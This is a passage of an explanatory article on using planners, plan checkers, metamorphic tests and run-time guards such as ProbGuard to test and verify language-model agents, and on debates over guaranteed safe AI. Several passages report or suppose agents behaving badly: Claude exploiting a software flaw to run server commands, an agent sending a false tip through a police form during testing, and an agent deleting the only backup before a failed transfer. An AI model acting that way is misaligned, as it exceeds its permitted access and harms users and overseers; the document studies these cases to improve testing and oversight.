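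Language models have since become much better planners. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared them with classical planners on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, and some had plans of more than 1,000 steps. The language models received the PDDL files, two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes, but could not use tools. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task. The table compares the best language model with the best planner, Scorpion Maidu.

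| Domain (45 tasks each) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|
| Childsnack | 44 | 23 |
| Spanner | 45 | 30 |
| Blocksworld | 34 | 29 |
| Floortile | 25 | 21 |
| Transport | 30 | 33 |
| Sokoban | 15 | 22 |
| Miconic | 36 | 45 |
| Rovers | 16 | 31 |
| Total | 245 | 234 |

Using the stronger of the two in each domain would have solved 279 tasks, so they complement each other. The language models improved quickly, with GPT-3.5 solving none of the tasks, GPT-4.1 solving 20 and GPT-5 solving 205. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names in the PDDL files with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 tasks, but GPT-5 fell to 152. The planners need far less computation than the language models, often finishing within seconds on one processor core.

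A planner therefore no longer has to make up for a language model's inability to plan, but it can still guarantee that a plan is valid. Corrêa and colleagues counted a language model's plan only if VAL, a plan-checking program, accepted it. Such a checker starts from the initial state. For each action in turn, it tests the preconditions and applies the effects. Checking a 1,000-step plan takes only 1,000 of these updates, however hard the plan was to find.

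A test oracle could use the same division of labour. When an agent fails from some state, a language model can suggest a better plan from there. If the checker accepts the plan, the failure was avoidable. Otherwise, the tester discards the plan. If the planning task is deterministic and correctly described, the language model's mistakes can cause missed bugs but not false alarms. Showing that a failure was unavoidable still requires an exhaustive search. Classical planners also still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

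If actions have several possible outcomes, the language model has to supply a policy instead of a fixed plan, and it can write that policy as a program. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025) tests this approach in ten standard planning domains.

The language models wrote some programs as policies, which choose each action directly, and others as heuristics, which guide a search. The policies were faster on simpler problems, while the guided search solved more complex ones. The programs were competitive with classical planners on easy domains. A short program is much easier to analyse than the language model that wrote it, so the verification methods for small policies could apply to it.

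### Locating the first invalid step

A checker can also show where a plan goes wrong. Kumar and Cohen (2026), in *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners*, used this to teach language models the rules of a task. In one task, the model had to find a path between two rooms on an 8×8 grid without crossing a wall. The language model DeepSeek V3 received a map, but only 16% of its paths were valid. Taking a majority vote over five attempts raised this to 59%. The new method works as follows:

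1. The language model writes its plan as a series of small function calls, such as one that lists the permitted moves from a cell.
2. A simulator follows the plan and stops at the first move that breaks a rule.
3. The simulator or a planner supplies the correct answer to that call, for example that only north and south are possible from cell (3, 4).
4. The program adds this question and answer to the prompt for later tasks.

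The program ignores everything after the first invalid move, because that move leaves the state undefined. After 60 training tasks, 89% of the paths were valid, and all the valid paths reached the goal. The corrections took up about 2,000 characters. A prompt with up to 20,000 characters of complete solutions succeeded in only 9% of cases.

An invalid step, such as walking through a wall, breaks the rules of the task, whereas the truck's fault at (4, 2) was a permitted action that gave up a guarantee. In four of the five domains, the program can also correct the first permitted move that makes the path longer than necessary, which is closer to fault analysis.

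After training, the language model works without the checker, and 11% of its paths were still invalid. If an invalid step could do harm, the checker would still be needed. Kumar and Cohen also tried corrections with random errors and corrections written by another language model. The method still helped, but less as the corrections became less reliable. This result is relevant to text environments, which may have no exact simulator, but these experiments still used a simulator to locate the errors.

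### Comparing two runs of a household robot

Metamorphic testing, which compares a situation with an easier or harder version of it, does not need a written model of the environment. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to agents that control a robot in simulated homes. In one test, the agent needed 367 steps to find a toilet, but only 113 when the testers added an intermediate destination. The second route also ends at the toilet, so it solves the original task and shows that the first route was inefficient.

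The method changes a task by adding a detour, inserting an unrelated action, making the goal stricter (for example, "pick up the pillow" instead of "find the pillow") or altering something irrelevant, such as the lighting. None of these changes should make the task quicker to complete. If one does, the shorter run usually provides a better solution to the original task, which is the evidence Steinmetz and colleagues require for a bug.

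On average, 31.9% of the tests exposed an inefficient decision, with rates from 18.7% to 67.2% depending on the agent and the task. The size of the improvement over other methods is less clear, because Wu and colleagues report a 16.8% relative improvement over the best competing method in one place but give the competing methods a detection rate of only 5.7% in another.

These tests detect wasted steps, but the same reasoning applies to harm. A tester could run the agent twice on a copy of the police page, once with the original instructions and once with an added ban on sending forms. If the agent performs a harmless example task under the ban, that task was also available in the first run, so the false tip was avoidable.

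### Guards that watch the agent at run time

Several tools check a language-model agent while it works. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentSpec and GuardAgent, which compare the agent's actions with written rules, and ShieldAgent, which also estimates how relevant each rule is. The paper argues that such guards often react too late. For instance, a rule against collisions is little use once a collision is unavoidable.

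Their own guard, ProbGuard, estimates the risk in advance. As in predicate abstraction, it groups the agent's situations into abstract states by yes-or-no conditions that a designer chooses, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". ProbGuard then counts how often recorded runs move from one abstract state to another. The estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

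(nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ),

where nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of all recorded moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of next states that the designer considers possible. Suppose the recordings contain 20 moves from a state with three possible successors, one of which never occurred. ProbGuard gives that successor a probability of 1/23, or about 4%, instead of treating it as impossible.

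The result is a Markov chain. A model checker uses it to compute the probability that the agent will stay safe, and ProbGuard intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold. In an example with a threshold of 0.9, the agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on, and the probability of staying safe is 0.86. ProbGuard adds a warning to the agent's prompt, which the agent can ignore. The warning names the rule, the current state and the risky transition.

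With an agent based on the small model GPT-4o-mini, such warnings reduced unsafe behaviour in household tasks by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% as many tasks as before. Stopping the agent instead of warning it reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks than it did with warnings. Each check took less than 50 milliseconds.

Wang and colleagues also tested ProbGuard on a driving system that does not use a language model. The table shows how many seconds before a violation ProbGuard gave its warning, for four of the seven scenarios. A higher threshold makes ProbGuard stricter.

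| Scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing to stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Failing to stop at a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Failing to yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The lowest threshold raised no false alarms, but its warning came only a hundredth of a second ahead, too late to be useful. Each Markov chain came from only 30 recorded runs, far fewer than a formal guarantee would require.

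Some of the traffic rules concern a sequence of events. For example, if the road is clear, a car must start moving within 10 seconds after the light turns green. ProbGuard turns this rule into a counter that starts at 100 when the light changes and drops by one every tenth of a second. The counter returns to idle if the car moves in time and otherwise enters a "violated" state. This turns a rule about history into a condition on the current state, which all the planning methods can handle. It also enlarges the state space, since this counter has 103 possible values and two such counters have 10,609 combinations. A rule such as "ask the user before deleting a file" needs only one extra yes-or-no variable per file.

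ProbGuard differs from the shields for small policies because its Markov chain combines the agent's behaviour with the environment's. Its estimate therefore describes what will probably happen if this agent behaves as it did in the recordings. It doesn't show whether every policy would fail from a given state or only this agent tends to. A new version of the language model may also need new recordings. The estimate leaves out any difference between runs that the chosen conditions don't cover, such as whether the agent has read a malicious instruction.

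### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a far more ambitious use of formal models. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can also be a bound on the probability of harm. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency funds work on the idea through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme.

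The truck proof has this structure. Its world model is the rules for speed and position, its specification is that p never exceeds 10, and its proof is the invariant. But the largest safety proofs for learned policies described earlier cover eight blocks, and the proposal is meant to extend to powerful AI systems acting in the real world.

Critics doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), points out that a proof is about symbols and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate. Nobody has a model of a human body or a society that would support such proofs, and nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use one. Even in the truck example, the proof's conclusion was false in practice because the model left out one rare surge.

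This objection is stronger for a capable agent, which may take actions that the model does not contain. In the first category that Anthropic reported, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. A model that represents a website as pages, links and forms would not include that action, so a proof based on the model would not cover it. An agent that looks for ways around obstacles tends to find the gaps in a written model, just as a planner tends to find the errors in a learned world model.

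Supporters can reply that narrow domains and partial guarantees are still useful. If the aim is only to stop test runs from sending data to real websites, the planning model has to describe the network connection, but not the police or what they do with a tip. Anthropic took a simple measure of this kind after the July incident. Bot Mutiny reports that the company turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. However, tests on imitation websites may not reveal everything an agent would do on real ones.

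The reply is convincing for harms that depend on something software controls, such as payments above a limit, deleted files or messages to outside addresses. It is much weaker for bad advice or deception, where the harm depends on what a reader believes and does next. Partial guarantees could therefore make many agents safer without achieving the larger proposal's goals.

### What if AI writes the models and the proofs?

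AI systems can now write proofs of research-level mathematics in languages such as Lean, in which a small program checks every step, so people can rely on a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Such proofs could help when there are too many states to search, because a proof does not have to list the states and need not get longer as their number grows. The argument that a truck policy is safe on a track of any length depended on a formula for the stopping position, which a person had to find. An AI system could propose similar formulas for more complicated tasks, and the checker would reject any that did not work.

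The checker confirms only that the conclusion follows from the model and the failure condition. As proofs become easier to produce, a larger share of the remaining risk will come from errors in the model or the condition.

AI systems can write these models too, but no program can check a model against the world the way Lean checks a proof. One safeguard is to have two language models separately write models of the same environment. A planner can then search for a sequence of actions for which the two predict different results, as in Verma and colleagues' method for learning what an agent can do, and an experiment can show which is right. If each omits 2% of the true preconditions and effects, and their omissions are independent, only about 0.04% will be missing from both. Language models trained on similar text probably share many omissions, so the real figure would be higher.

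Planning is most likely to help when the environment is software, because its code can replace much of the handwritten model. For example, an AI system might prove from a payment tool's source code that no sequence of calls can exceed a daily transfer limit. That guarantee would hold for any agent that can pay only through this tool, however large its language model is.

### Which planning methods carry over

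The test for avoidable failures is the easiest to apply to agents built on language models. A tester can save the state of a simulated environment at several points in a run and let other agents continue from there. If one of them has the same information as the original agent and finishes the task without causing harm, the failure was avoidable in that environment.

Other agents can also help locate the fault, but with less certainty. If a run fails at step 40 and other agents find a harmless way to continue from step 20, there must be a fault at step 20 or later, assuming the environment always responds in the same way. If they find no harmless way to continue from step 21, the state at that point may be unsafe, or they may not have tried hard enough. Finding an exact answer requires a model small enough to search completely.

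The definition of a fault is useful even without an exact search. Suppose an agent has to move a database to a new server. It deletes the only backup and starts the transfer, which fails and destroys the data. The fault was starting the transfer without a backup, and it would have been a fault even if the transfer had succeeded. Someone who reads the log might blame the deletion, but the data was not yet at risk at that point because the agent could still have made a new backup.

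Testers can also search over the environment's behaviour when the agent is built on a language model. They can vary the web pages, the tools' error messages and the simulated user's replies to look for a combination that leads to harm. The search needs a measure of how close each run came to failure. For the police form, the distance could be 3 if the page contains a sensitive form, 2 if the agent decides to use the form, 1 if the agent fills it in and 0 if the agent sends it. A run in which the agent fills in the form and then leaves the page without sending it is not a failure, but it is a good place to continue the search.

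Methods for proving properties of a policy currently can't be applied to agents built on language models, because they work only on small networks or decision trees. Testing the agent by calling it once in every reachable state works only if its tools and memory allow very few states. Otherwise, a proof has to cover something smaller than the agent, such as a program it has written, the guard that checks its actions, or the tool through which it acts.
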